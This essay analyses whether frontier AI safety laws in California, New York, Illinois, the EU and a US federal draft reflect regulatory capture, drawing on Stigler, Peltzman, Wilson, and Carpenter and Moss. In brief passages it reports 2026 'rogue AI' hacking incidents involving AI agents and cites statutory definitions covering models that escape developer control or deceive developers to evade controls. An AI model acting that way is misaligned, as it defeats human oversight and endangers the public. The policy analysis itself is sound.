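# Distinguishing regulatory capture from public-interest regulation in AI policy

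## The dispute over AI safety laws and the laws at issue

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry diverts regulation from the public interest to its own. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and other older industries. Since 2023 it has become a standard objection to safety laws for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), largely because some of the companies these laws would bind have asked for them.

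The objection takes two forms. The first is that the leading AI companies want strict rules. An incumbent (a company already established in a market) can pay for lawyers, testers and auditors out of large revenues, but a start-up often cannot, so a demanding law keeps it out of the market. The second is that the companies want weak rules, and that they lobby to soften or delay a law, or support a mild one to avoid a harsh one. People who make the first accusation mostly want less regulation of AI, and people who make the second mostly want more. Critics have made both accusations against the same companies and, in California, over the same statute.

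### Who has made the charge

The dispute began on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence of a company that broke safety standards. A licence is a direct barrier to entry, and critics quickly objected. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that requiring licences for training would concentrate power further. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, had already warned at the hearing that new rules might amount to greenwashing or might impose burdens that only big companies could carry. Altman replied within days that capture was bad and that regulation should not apply to start-ups and open-source models below a capability threshold.

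Congress passed no licensing law, and the debate moved to the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers, among other things, to be able to shut down a dangerous model. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counts this "kill switch" among the bill's most controversial provisions in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks. Much of the industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

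Newsom signed a lighter successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law faced both accusations within about two weeks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law had emerged weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. On 14 October, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He said the company was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

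Anthropic had indeed backed the bill, and California State Assembly analysts listed it among the supporters, alongside civil society, labour and AI safety groups. Two technology trade bodies, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two other technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The industry was therefore divided, and anyone who claims that it got the law it wanted has to specify which part of the industry they mean.

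Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks a week later. He said that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and he repeated the company's preference for a single national standard. The statute mostly supports his point about revenue. His point about customers is weaker, because the theory of entry barriers concerns start-ups that want to train competing models, not those that buy Anthropic's.

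Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made the weak-rules charge in July 2026, when he signed a state AI safety law. He said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling "because many are captive to special interests", as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, had both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald.

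The dispute resumed on a larger scale in September 2026, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that Amodei published an essay with new regulatory proposals, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a potential pause in AI development the same weekend. Sacks had repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as regulatory capture. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that the frontier companies had an incentive to broker a slowdown because it could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business over the long term. Accusations of capture usually conflate sincerity and profit, but a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it, and neither fact settles whether the rule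 is good.

Others asked what the companies stood to gain from the warnings. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, noted that both companies were seeking new capital ahead of stock market listings. It also reported that experts and former government evaluators saw the companies as trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate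 AI*, rejected Trump's position and argued that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not supply the solution.

### Frontier developers and the harms in question

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, plan and answer questions across many subjects. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so legislators use the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A training threshold in FLOP refers to the total number of operations, not the number per second.

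California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip of 2023, would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. The three states also set a revenue threshold, defining a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on these large developers.

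The harms that concern these legislatures are extreme. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
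- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The definition also does not cover biased decisions, deepfakes, job losses or the lawful activities of the federal government, including the military uses that worry Shoker.

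This high bar had a practical consequence in 2026, when SB 53 did not cover that year's OpenAI hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener called that a mistake. The likely reason is the statute's definition of a "critical safety incident", the kind that a developer must report. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A developer must report a harmless incident only if a model, outside a test, deceives the developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Those who believe the weak-rules charge can cite this gap, but it does not show who wanted it, and legislators drafting the law in 2025 could have missed the problem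 without outside influence.

### What the five texts require

The dispute centres on three state laws, one European law and one federal draft. Their status in December 2026 is as follows.

| Text and status | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53. In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500m revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | State Attorney General | $1m per violation |
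| New York RAISE Act, as amended. In force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; file ownership details and pay a share of running costs | State Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | State Attorney General | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
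| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules. Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP or by designation | All: technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data. Most powerful models: assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
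| Great American AI Act. Discussion draft of June 2026, not law | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with over $50m revenue; heavier duties for large developers | Framework, model reports and 15-day incident reports; audit by a licensed verifier every six months | Federal government; state attorneys general may seek injunctions | $1m per violation, with each day a separate violation |

The state laws share a design, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains as a response to a shortage of evidence. In its account, the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose their reasoning, while public bodies gain the means to check the companies' claims. The central document is the safety framework, in which a large developer describes how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how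 it protects the model's weights and when it calls in outsiders.

SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no level of safety that a model must meet. A large developer breaks the law by failing to publish its framework, making false statements about it, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own rules. This supports the charge that the rules are weak. The treatment of smaller companies, however, is evidence against the charge that the law creates a barrier to entry. A company with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report on each new model and disclose critical incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute,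 to widen access to computing power if the state funds it.

Singer and colleagues list basic choices about carrying out California's SB 53 that are still open, including which companies it should cover and how detailed a framework must be. SB 53 leaves duties under other statutes in place, so the state can use those laws too. On 15 November, the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. By early December, the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

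Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the law close to California's. Among other changes, they cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a test based on computing costs with one based on revenue in the definition of a large developer, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

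Much of the final wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 clause for clause. Where the two differ, the RAISE Act is usually a little stricter. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and the state's new office must agree to any departure from quarterly reporting on the risks of models used internally. Under SB 53, companies can set any reasonable alternative schedule themselves.

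Illinois went further than California or New York. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the yearly audit as the main novelty. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents and judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Large developers also share the state's costs of running the scheme. CSIS notes that earlier versions of the California and New York bills also included an audit requirement, but both states dropped it.

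The European Union's rules cover more companies and more kinds of harm than the American laws. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS points out that the European approach counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage as harms, while the American laws count only mass casualties and very large losses. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

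The Great American AI Act would write most of the state approach into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft for comment before formally introducing it, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft would require disclosure and audits, but not government approval before a model's release. It would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

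The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws line by line. The draft's $50 million revenue minimum would exempt the smallest frontier developers from duties that the states impose. Its definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, so it could cover some hacks that SB 53 does not, but it leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer. The draft would also have the government license the auditors, which Illinois did not do.

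These texts do little to show which of the two accusations is right, or whether the innocent explanation is. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what leading companies already do became law. A critic could see this as the industry getting its way, and a legislator could see it as a reasonable way to regulate a technology that nobody yet understands well. The $500 million threshold exempts most entrants, which counts against Sacks's accusation. But an incumbent that already publishes a safety framework gives up little by supporting a law that requires one. Whether or not a company had skewed the rules in its favor, we would expect the law to be light and the company to support it and profit from it, so telling a captured law from one that serves the public requires other evidence.

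## How interest groups obtain favourable regulation

For most of the twentieth century, economists explained regulation with the public-interest theory, in which governments regulate to correct market failures. For example, a monopolist overcharges, a factory's smoke harms people who buy nothing from it, or a buyer cannot judge what a seller is offering. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2021), a collection of essays, traces the theory to the British economist Cecil Pigou and to the idea of a benevolent planner.

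AI safety laws fit public-interest theory easily. A developer whose model contributes to a billion-dollar accident may not bear the whole loss, so it has too little reason to prevent one, and outsiders cannot see what the developer knows about its own models. A legislature that cared only about correcting these two problems could plausibly write something like SB 53. But the theory assumes that the legislature has good intentions, and does not explain why politicians who need votes and money would choose the rule that serves the public best.

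Economists had not checked whether regulation worked, either. In 1962 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Claire Friedland tested its effect on electricity prices across American states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states did not regulate the industry. They found that prices in regulated and unregulated states differed by less than 5%. The finding changed the field, but it was wrong. Sam Peltzman, a student and later a colleague of Stigler's, reran the figures and explained in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that a miscoded variable and the wrong kind of logarithm had hidden most of the effect. Regulation had apparently cut prices by about a quarter, although the estimate remained statistically weak. Other studies had found that regulation raised prices in industries that would otherwise have been competitive, such as transport, and economists wanted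 to know why.

### What an industry wants and how it pays

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and ...". He analysed it as a product that industries want and politicians can supply in exchange for political support.

The state can help an industry because it alone may lawfully coerce people. Stigler listed four favours that an industry might seek. The most obvious is money. US airlines received $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies through 1968, some of it for planes that carried no mail. The second is control over who may enter the market. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Third, an industry may want the state to hold back substitutes for its product or encourage goods that people use with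 it. Butter producers, for example, would like less margarine and more bread. Fourth, it may want the state to fix prices, because firms that agree privately on a high price are tempted to undercut one another.

Stigler thought that a powerful industry would usually rather have a barrier against competitors than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then claim a share. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry, but the existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. The quota's official purpose was national defence, but Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, since the Treasury would have kept the proceeds.

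A democracy can keep such a quota because most voters have little reason to oppose it. The United States had about 200 million people at the time, so the quota cost each of them roughly $25 a year. Finding out about it, let alone fighting it, would have cost most people more than that. The economist Anthony Downs had called such voters rationally ignorant in 1957. Voters also could not vote on the oil quota separately, because they elect representatives for years at a time and across hundreds of issues.

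Groups that know their interests must still organise. Stigler drew here on the economist Mancur Olson, who had explained in 1965 why small groups do this better than large ones. Everyone in an industry benefits from a favourable rule, including firms that did nothing to obtain it, so each firm is tempted to let the others pay. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to an industry and the lobbying costs $5 million. If the industry has five equal firms, each gains $20 million, and any one of them would profit even if it paid for all the lobbying. If there are a thousand equal firms, each gains $100,000 and none will pay alone. The handful of companies that train frontier models are like the five firms. The people a safety law protects are worse placed than the thousand firms, because there are millions of them and few know what they stand to lose.

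In return for favourable regulation, a political party receives what Stigler called "votes and resources", the latter including campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He also conjectured that so many politicians are lawyers because every business needs a lawyer and can conveniently send money to a congressman's law firm. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded campaigns to elect a successor, while the people spared ten small costs will hardly notice. Stigler therefore saw little point in criticising regulators. Anyone who wanted a different Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated railways and trucking, would have to change its political support and reward its commissioners for something other than serving the carriers.

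Stigler did not think that industries get everything they want. Public procedures are slow and expensive, and they give powerful outsiders a say. Small firms also have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. The lenient treatment of small companies in the AI laws is therefore no evidence that those laws are free of industry influence, since small companies and their investors lobby too.

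### Truck weights and occupational licences

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state regulation. One was the limit on truck weight, which every state had by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. If interest groups had shaped the limits, he reasoned, states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where the average rail journey was long, because trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. He also included the share of a state's roads with a high-quality surface, assuming that the public would worry about damage to weak roads. He then estimated an equation in which a state's weight limit depended on all three factors.

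The results were in the expected direction. For four-wheel trucks, an extra 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. The three factors together accounted for half of the variation among the 48 states, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler wrote that all three factors were statistically significant, but road quality was not significant in the six-wheel equation (its t-value was 1.15, and the usual standard is about 2). It was significant in the four-wheel equation, so the factor representing the public's interest helped explain the limits alongside the two representing private interests.

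The main weakness of the rail-distance evidence is that states with long rail hauls may simply have had fewer people per square mile, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads, so a legislature with no interest in the railways might have chosen the same limits. Stigler's better evidence, which he mentions only in passing, is that Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't change the damage its load does to the road, but only a truck that ran between stations could replace a train.

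For his second test, Stigler looked at when states began to license 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians. Licensing keeps out competitors because working without a licence is a crime. He expected a state to license an occupation earlier if its members made up more of the workforce, which gave them votes, and if more of them lived in large cities, where they could organise more easily. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he predicted. Some of the other 13 were in the opposite direction. For embalmers, the two factors explained less than 1% of the variation in licensing dates.

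Stigler conceded that these results were "not robust" and blamed crude data. For instance, he counted barbers in 1930, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910. A comparison of whole professions in 1960 gave him a little more support. Median earnings averaged $8,741 in the licensed professions and $5,768 in the unlicensed ones, and members of licensed professions were much more often self-employed, so fewer of them faced an employer with a reason to fight licensing. But Carrigan and Coglianese again offer a public-interest explanation. Customers in a large city know little about the strangers who treat or advise them, and licensing does the most good where many people use a service, so a state acting in the public interest would also have started with occupations that were concentrated in large cities or widely used.

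Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the theory the most promising account of capture but found significant weaknesses in both its logic and the research behind it. Defenders of regulation also strengthened their case. Thomas and Thomas (2022), in *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, describe how the economist Andrei Shleifer and several co-authors came to argue that the growth of regulation in the twentieth century was efficient. Shleifer's reason, given in his essay for Lancieri and Zingales, is that private lawsuits often fail to correct market failures because large firms can afford better lawyers than the people they harm.

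### Peltzman's regulator

Stigler's theory had a gap of its own. If producers are organised and buyers are not, a captured regulator should give the industry the full monopoly price, yet regulators seldom do. In 1976 Peltzman turned the theory into a mathematical model in which buyers also matter. The regulator chooses a price *p* to make political support, *M*, as large as possible:

maximise *M*(*p*, *π*), where *π* = *f*(*p*)

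Here *π* is the industry's profit, and *f* describes how profit depends on price. Profit is zero at the competitive price, rises until the price reaches the level a monopolist would choose, and then falls as buyers leave. For a given profit, a higher price costs the regulator support among buyers. For a given price, a higher profit brings support from producers. The regulator does best at the price where the two effects of a further small increase cancel out:

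(support gained per extra dollar of profit) × (extra profit per dollar of price) = (support lost per dollar of price)

The right-hand side is positive because buyers dislike paying more. The extra profit on the left must then be positive too, so profit is still rising with price, and the price is below the monopoly level. At the competitive price, a small increase brings in extra profit on every unit sold. Unless buyers punish the regulator severely, it gains by raising the price and settles between the competitive and monopoly levels.

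A numerical example shows how much this can be worth to an industry. Suppose that a product costs $20 to make and that people buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. The competitive price is $20, and a monopolist would charge $60 for a profit of $1,600. Suppose also that the regulator gains one unit of support for each dollar of industry profit and loses 40 units for each dollar added to the price. It then maximises its support by setting the price at $40. This is half the monopolist's increase over the competitive price, but the industry still makes $1,200, three quarters of the monopoly profit. If buyers were better organised and the regulator lost 60 units for each dollar added to the price, it would choose $30, and profit would fall to $700.

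The model also explains why regulation raises prices in some industries and lowers them in others. A small cut from the monopoly price barely reduces the industry's profit, because profit is at its maximum there, and it wins the regulator support from buyers. The model therefore predicts that regulation will lower prices in monopolies and raise them in competitive industries. The corrected electricity figures fit the prediction for monopolies, and the transport studies fit the one for competitive industries. Stigler eventually accepted this broader version of his theory.

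A moderate AI law could come from a regulator balancing support from developers against support from the public, or from a conscientious regulator weighing safety against innovation.

### Who pays, who gains and who lobbies

Peltzman's model has only two groups. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, considered how costs and benefits might fall on any groups. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson thought capture theory was misguided and sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test it. In the resulting book, published in 1980, he distinguished four kinds of politics, which DeLong (1982) describes in *Models of Regulation*. The table pairs an example of each, from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, with an AI policy of the same type.

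| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | Standard example | A comparable AI policy | Expected lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing a tax loophole | Safety duties that only large developers pay for | Developers oppose it |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client politics | River and harbour works | A licence that keeps out future entrants and raises prices | Incumbents support it, and few resist |
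| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | A rule that burdens existing start-ups and helps incumbents | Two organised sides fight |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Higher welfare spending | Public testing of models, paid for from general taxation | No industry dominates |

A safety law whose cost falls on a few large developers belongs in the first row. Each developer has a lot to lose and can organise easily, while the public has little reason to pay attention, so the industry will probably oppose such a law strongly. It passes only if someone (Wilson's "entrepreneur") can rouse the public, which is easiest after a disaster. SB 1047, which failed in 2024 after much of the industry fought it, largely fits this pattern.

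If entrants bear the costs instead, the prediction reverses. Companies that do not yet exist cannot lobby, and customers may not notice that prices are higher than they would have been. Incumbents gain, so they should support the law. The licensing agency that Sam Altman proposed in 2023 could have worked this way if it had covered small developers. But existing start-ups and their investors can resist, as Sacks and Gurley have done on start-ups' behalf, and the third row then describes the politics.

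SB 53 doesn't clearly fit any row. Its penalties apply only to large developers, so they should have united against it, yet Anthropic supported the bill while trade bodies representing technology companies opposed it. When a company backs a law that binds it, the most likely reasons are that the law costs it little, that it will cost rivals more, or that the company feared a worse alternative. Only the second reason is the client politics that Sacks alleges. An incumbent's support is therefore a reason to examine who pays, but it can't replace that examination.

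The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits of regulation will fall. Frontier AI is close to that situation, because no one can say how many catastrophes a safety framework will prevent, or what a yearly audit will cost a company that has never had one. People then lobby on guesses, and a company may oppose a rule that would have helped it.

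Wilson himself doubted that any single theory could explain regulation. He stressed officials' beliefs, professional training and fear of blame. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, saw approving a harmful drug as a catastrophe, but not the deaths of patients waiting for a good one. Wilson thought such fear leads agencies to write rules for even unlikely events. Critics who find an AI rule excessive should consider that explanation before concluding that an incumbent asked for it.

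### Peltzman's restatement

Industries have often failed to get the regulation they wanted, so it is too strong to say that they obtain it "as a rule". In the 1970s Congress passed environmental, workplace and consumer protection laws that the affected industries resisted. It then removed much of the regulation that had protected airlines and truckers, over those industries' objections. There are many later examples. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama administration, recalls in Lancieri and Zingales's collection that car manufacturers strenuously fought a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras, which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year.

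In a 2022 essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman later called the captured regulator of 1971 "overstated but highly provocative". He now distinguishes the creation of regulation, which industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist, from its operation, in which they usually play a prominent part. Under capture theory, he wrote in ProMarket (2021), "the industry interest will be heard and heeded", and any other group that wants influence will have to organise and apply pressure of its own.

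Peltzman's own experience taught him how hard it is to predict the first stage. In 1971 he served on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and rail. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned the committee's members and told them to drop the idea, because nearly every district had truckers and a branch of their union, and both were lobbying hard. Four years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years Congress had enacted every item on the committee's list. The lobby still opposed the reform, but inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was paying billions to cover the losses of a failed railway. Peltzman concludes that the status quo strongly resists change until it becomes too difficult to defend, and that neither Stigler's theory nor its successors can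 predict when that will happen.

He also observes that a worthwhile rule can still favour large firms. The FDA's tests of new drugs and the 2010 American banking reforms both imposed heavy administrative costs, which established companies could bear more easily than small ones, and many small banks left the market after the reforms.

If Peltzman is right, the years after an AI safety law passes reveal more about capture than the fight over whether to pass it. Much of what the state laws require is still undecided. Developers write the safety frameworks they must then obey, New York's new office has yet to begin supervising them, and Illinois's auditors will have to decide what counts as substantial compliance. A company that opposed one of these laws has as much reason to influence those decisions as a company that supported it.

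## What a proof of capture requires

People who suspect that an industry has shaped a rule usually begin by asking who gained from it. In 1975 Stigler added this approach to his theory as a way to discover a regulation's purpose. Since the announced goal may have little to do with the result, he wrote, "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this method, if an AI safety law leaves the largest developers better off and start-ups worse off, its purpose was to help the largest developers.

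The economist Roger Noll pointed out in 1989 that anyone who looks for a regulation's winners, and for organisations that represent them, is "virtually certain to succeed", because every regulation shifts income from some people to others. A ban on lead in paint, for example, enriches companies that already make lead-free paint, whether or not they had anything to do with the ban. A method that would find capture in every rule, even those of a legislature acting purely in the public interest, can't identify which rules are captured.

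*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives several examples of research that followed Stigler's method. In 1987, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace safety and environmental rules burdened small firms and Southern industries more than others, and concluded that other firms were using regulation to harm them. In 1992, Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance because it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have survived because American laws are hard to change or because the public liked it.

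Historians have relied on weak evidence too. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older the commission grew, he wrote, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Olney was only predicting what it would do. If an AI executive made the same prediction about New York's new AI office in an email, the email would show what the executive hoped for, but only the office's decisions could show whether the prediction came true.

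The two kinds of error can also reinforce each other. In *Capturing History*, Decker, Carpenter and Moss (2014) warn that a historian may use capture theory to infer what a regulator intended, and an economist may then cite that history as support for the theory.

### The definition and its three requirements

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. The diversion can happen in the writing of a law or in its application. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

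- give an account of the public interest that others could contest and show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, to bring about the shift, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter and Moss mention two possible definitions, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, without choosing between them. They ask only that the accuser commit to some definition. In the AI dispute, accusers seldom do. Sacks's complaint makes sense if the public mainly needs many competing developers, and Pritzker's makes sense if it mainly needs protection from catastrophes. A rule that serves one of these aims could damage the other.

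Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket a more practical benchmark based on what Congress intended when it passed the statute. An agency that moves away from the statute and toward the industry's wishes may be captured. This test could work for New York's AI office or the Illinois auditors, who must apply existing laws. It can't settle whether SB 53 is itself a captured law, because the accusation there is that companies distorted the legislature's intent.

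To show a shift, the accuser also needs a starting point, such as an earlier draft, the regulator's own analysis or a comparable law elsewhere. One example is the original version of New York's RAISE Act, whose penalties lawmakers later cut. The cut plainly moved the law in the companies' favor, but that doesn't prove it moved the law away from the public interest, since a governor might reasonably want the same penalties as California.

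Accusers most often skip the third requirement, evidence that the industry did something, and offer a motive instead. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) compare this to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a father and son quarrelling bitterly a few days before the father's murder, detectives should investigate the son, but no court should convict him because of the quarrel. Even a strong correlation between an industry's wishes and a regulator's decisions leaves other explanations open. Carpenter and Moss point out that the industry and the public may want the same thing on some questions.

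To prove capture, an accuser must show both what the industry did and that it helped shift the policy. Lobbying for a law that the legislature would have passed in the same form anyway is not capture, however cynical the lobbyist. The accuser need not prove that the industry caused the whole shift or rule out every other cause.

The word "industry" is partly shorthand, since Carpenter and Moss allow that trade unions or activists could also distort a regulation, for instance if they value safety more than the public does. SB 53's supporters included labour and AI safety groups, so a critic who thinks the law is too strict should consider their influence as well as Anthropic's.

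### Whether the intent requirement is too strict

Companies rarely write down that they want a rule because it will harm the public. Requiring proof of intent will therefore miss some real cases of capture, as Carpenter and Moss admit. They accept this risk because they think scholars and journalists currently find capture far too often.

Philip Wallach, who reviewed their book while at the Brookings Institution, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* and doubts that any case satisfies it without controversy. He also notes that cultural capture, which James Kwak describes in the same book, may not qualify. In cultural capture, regulators come to share an industry's outlook without any bargain. Carpenter's later summary of the definition in ProMarket leaves out the reference to intent.

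Capture is particularly hard to prove when an executive is sincere. Carpenter and Moss write at one point that an industry must "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. If that means the company must know that the public will suffer, a company that honestly believes its preferred rule is good for everyone can never be guilty of capture. On that reading, Amodei would not be guilty of it if, as Gavin Baker believes, he is sincere but also likely to profit.

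On a looser, more workable reading, the company must knowingly seek the policy change, and the change must harm the public, but the company need not realise that it does. This still excludes changes that benefit the company by accident or as a by-product, and it doesn't require proof of what executives believed about the harm. Lobbying records, proposed amendments and drafts can show what a company sought.

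Dropping intent altogether brings back Noll's problem. In another chapter of the book, Susan Webb Yackee studied rules that the US Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005. She inferred capture where an industry took a sustained and disproportionate part in the rulemaking and consistently influenced the outcome against the wishes of other political actors. Wallach objects that this test can't distinguish a business that captured the department from one that won the argument fairly. The test also lacks any account of the public interest.

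Wallach's broader complaint is that people use the word "capture" for political effect when they should offer evidence. Someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to explain why its policy is bad, because anyone who defends the policy looks like a tool of the industry. Richard Posner, in his chapter, suggests retiring the term. That seems unnecessary if people separate the question of whether a rule is harmful from the question of who caused the harm. A legislature can repair a harmful rule without answering the second question, and only those who blame a company need to prove that it was responsible.

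### Capture that adds rules and capture that removes them

Stigler mostly had in mind what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which established companies obtain stricter rules that keep competitors out. Sacks accuses Anthropic of this. The opposite is corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened, delayed or left unenforced. Critics who think lobbyists weakened SB 53 are alleging corrosive capture, although they seldom use the term.

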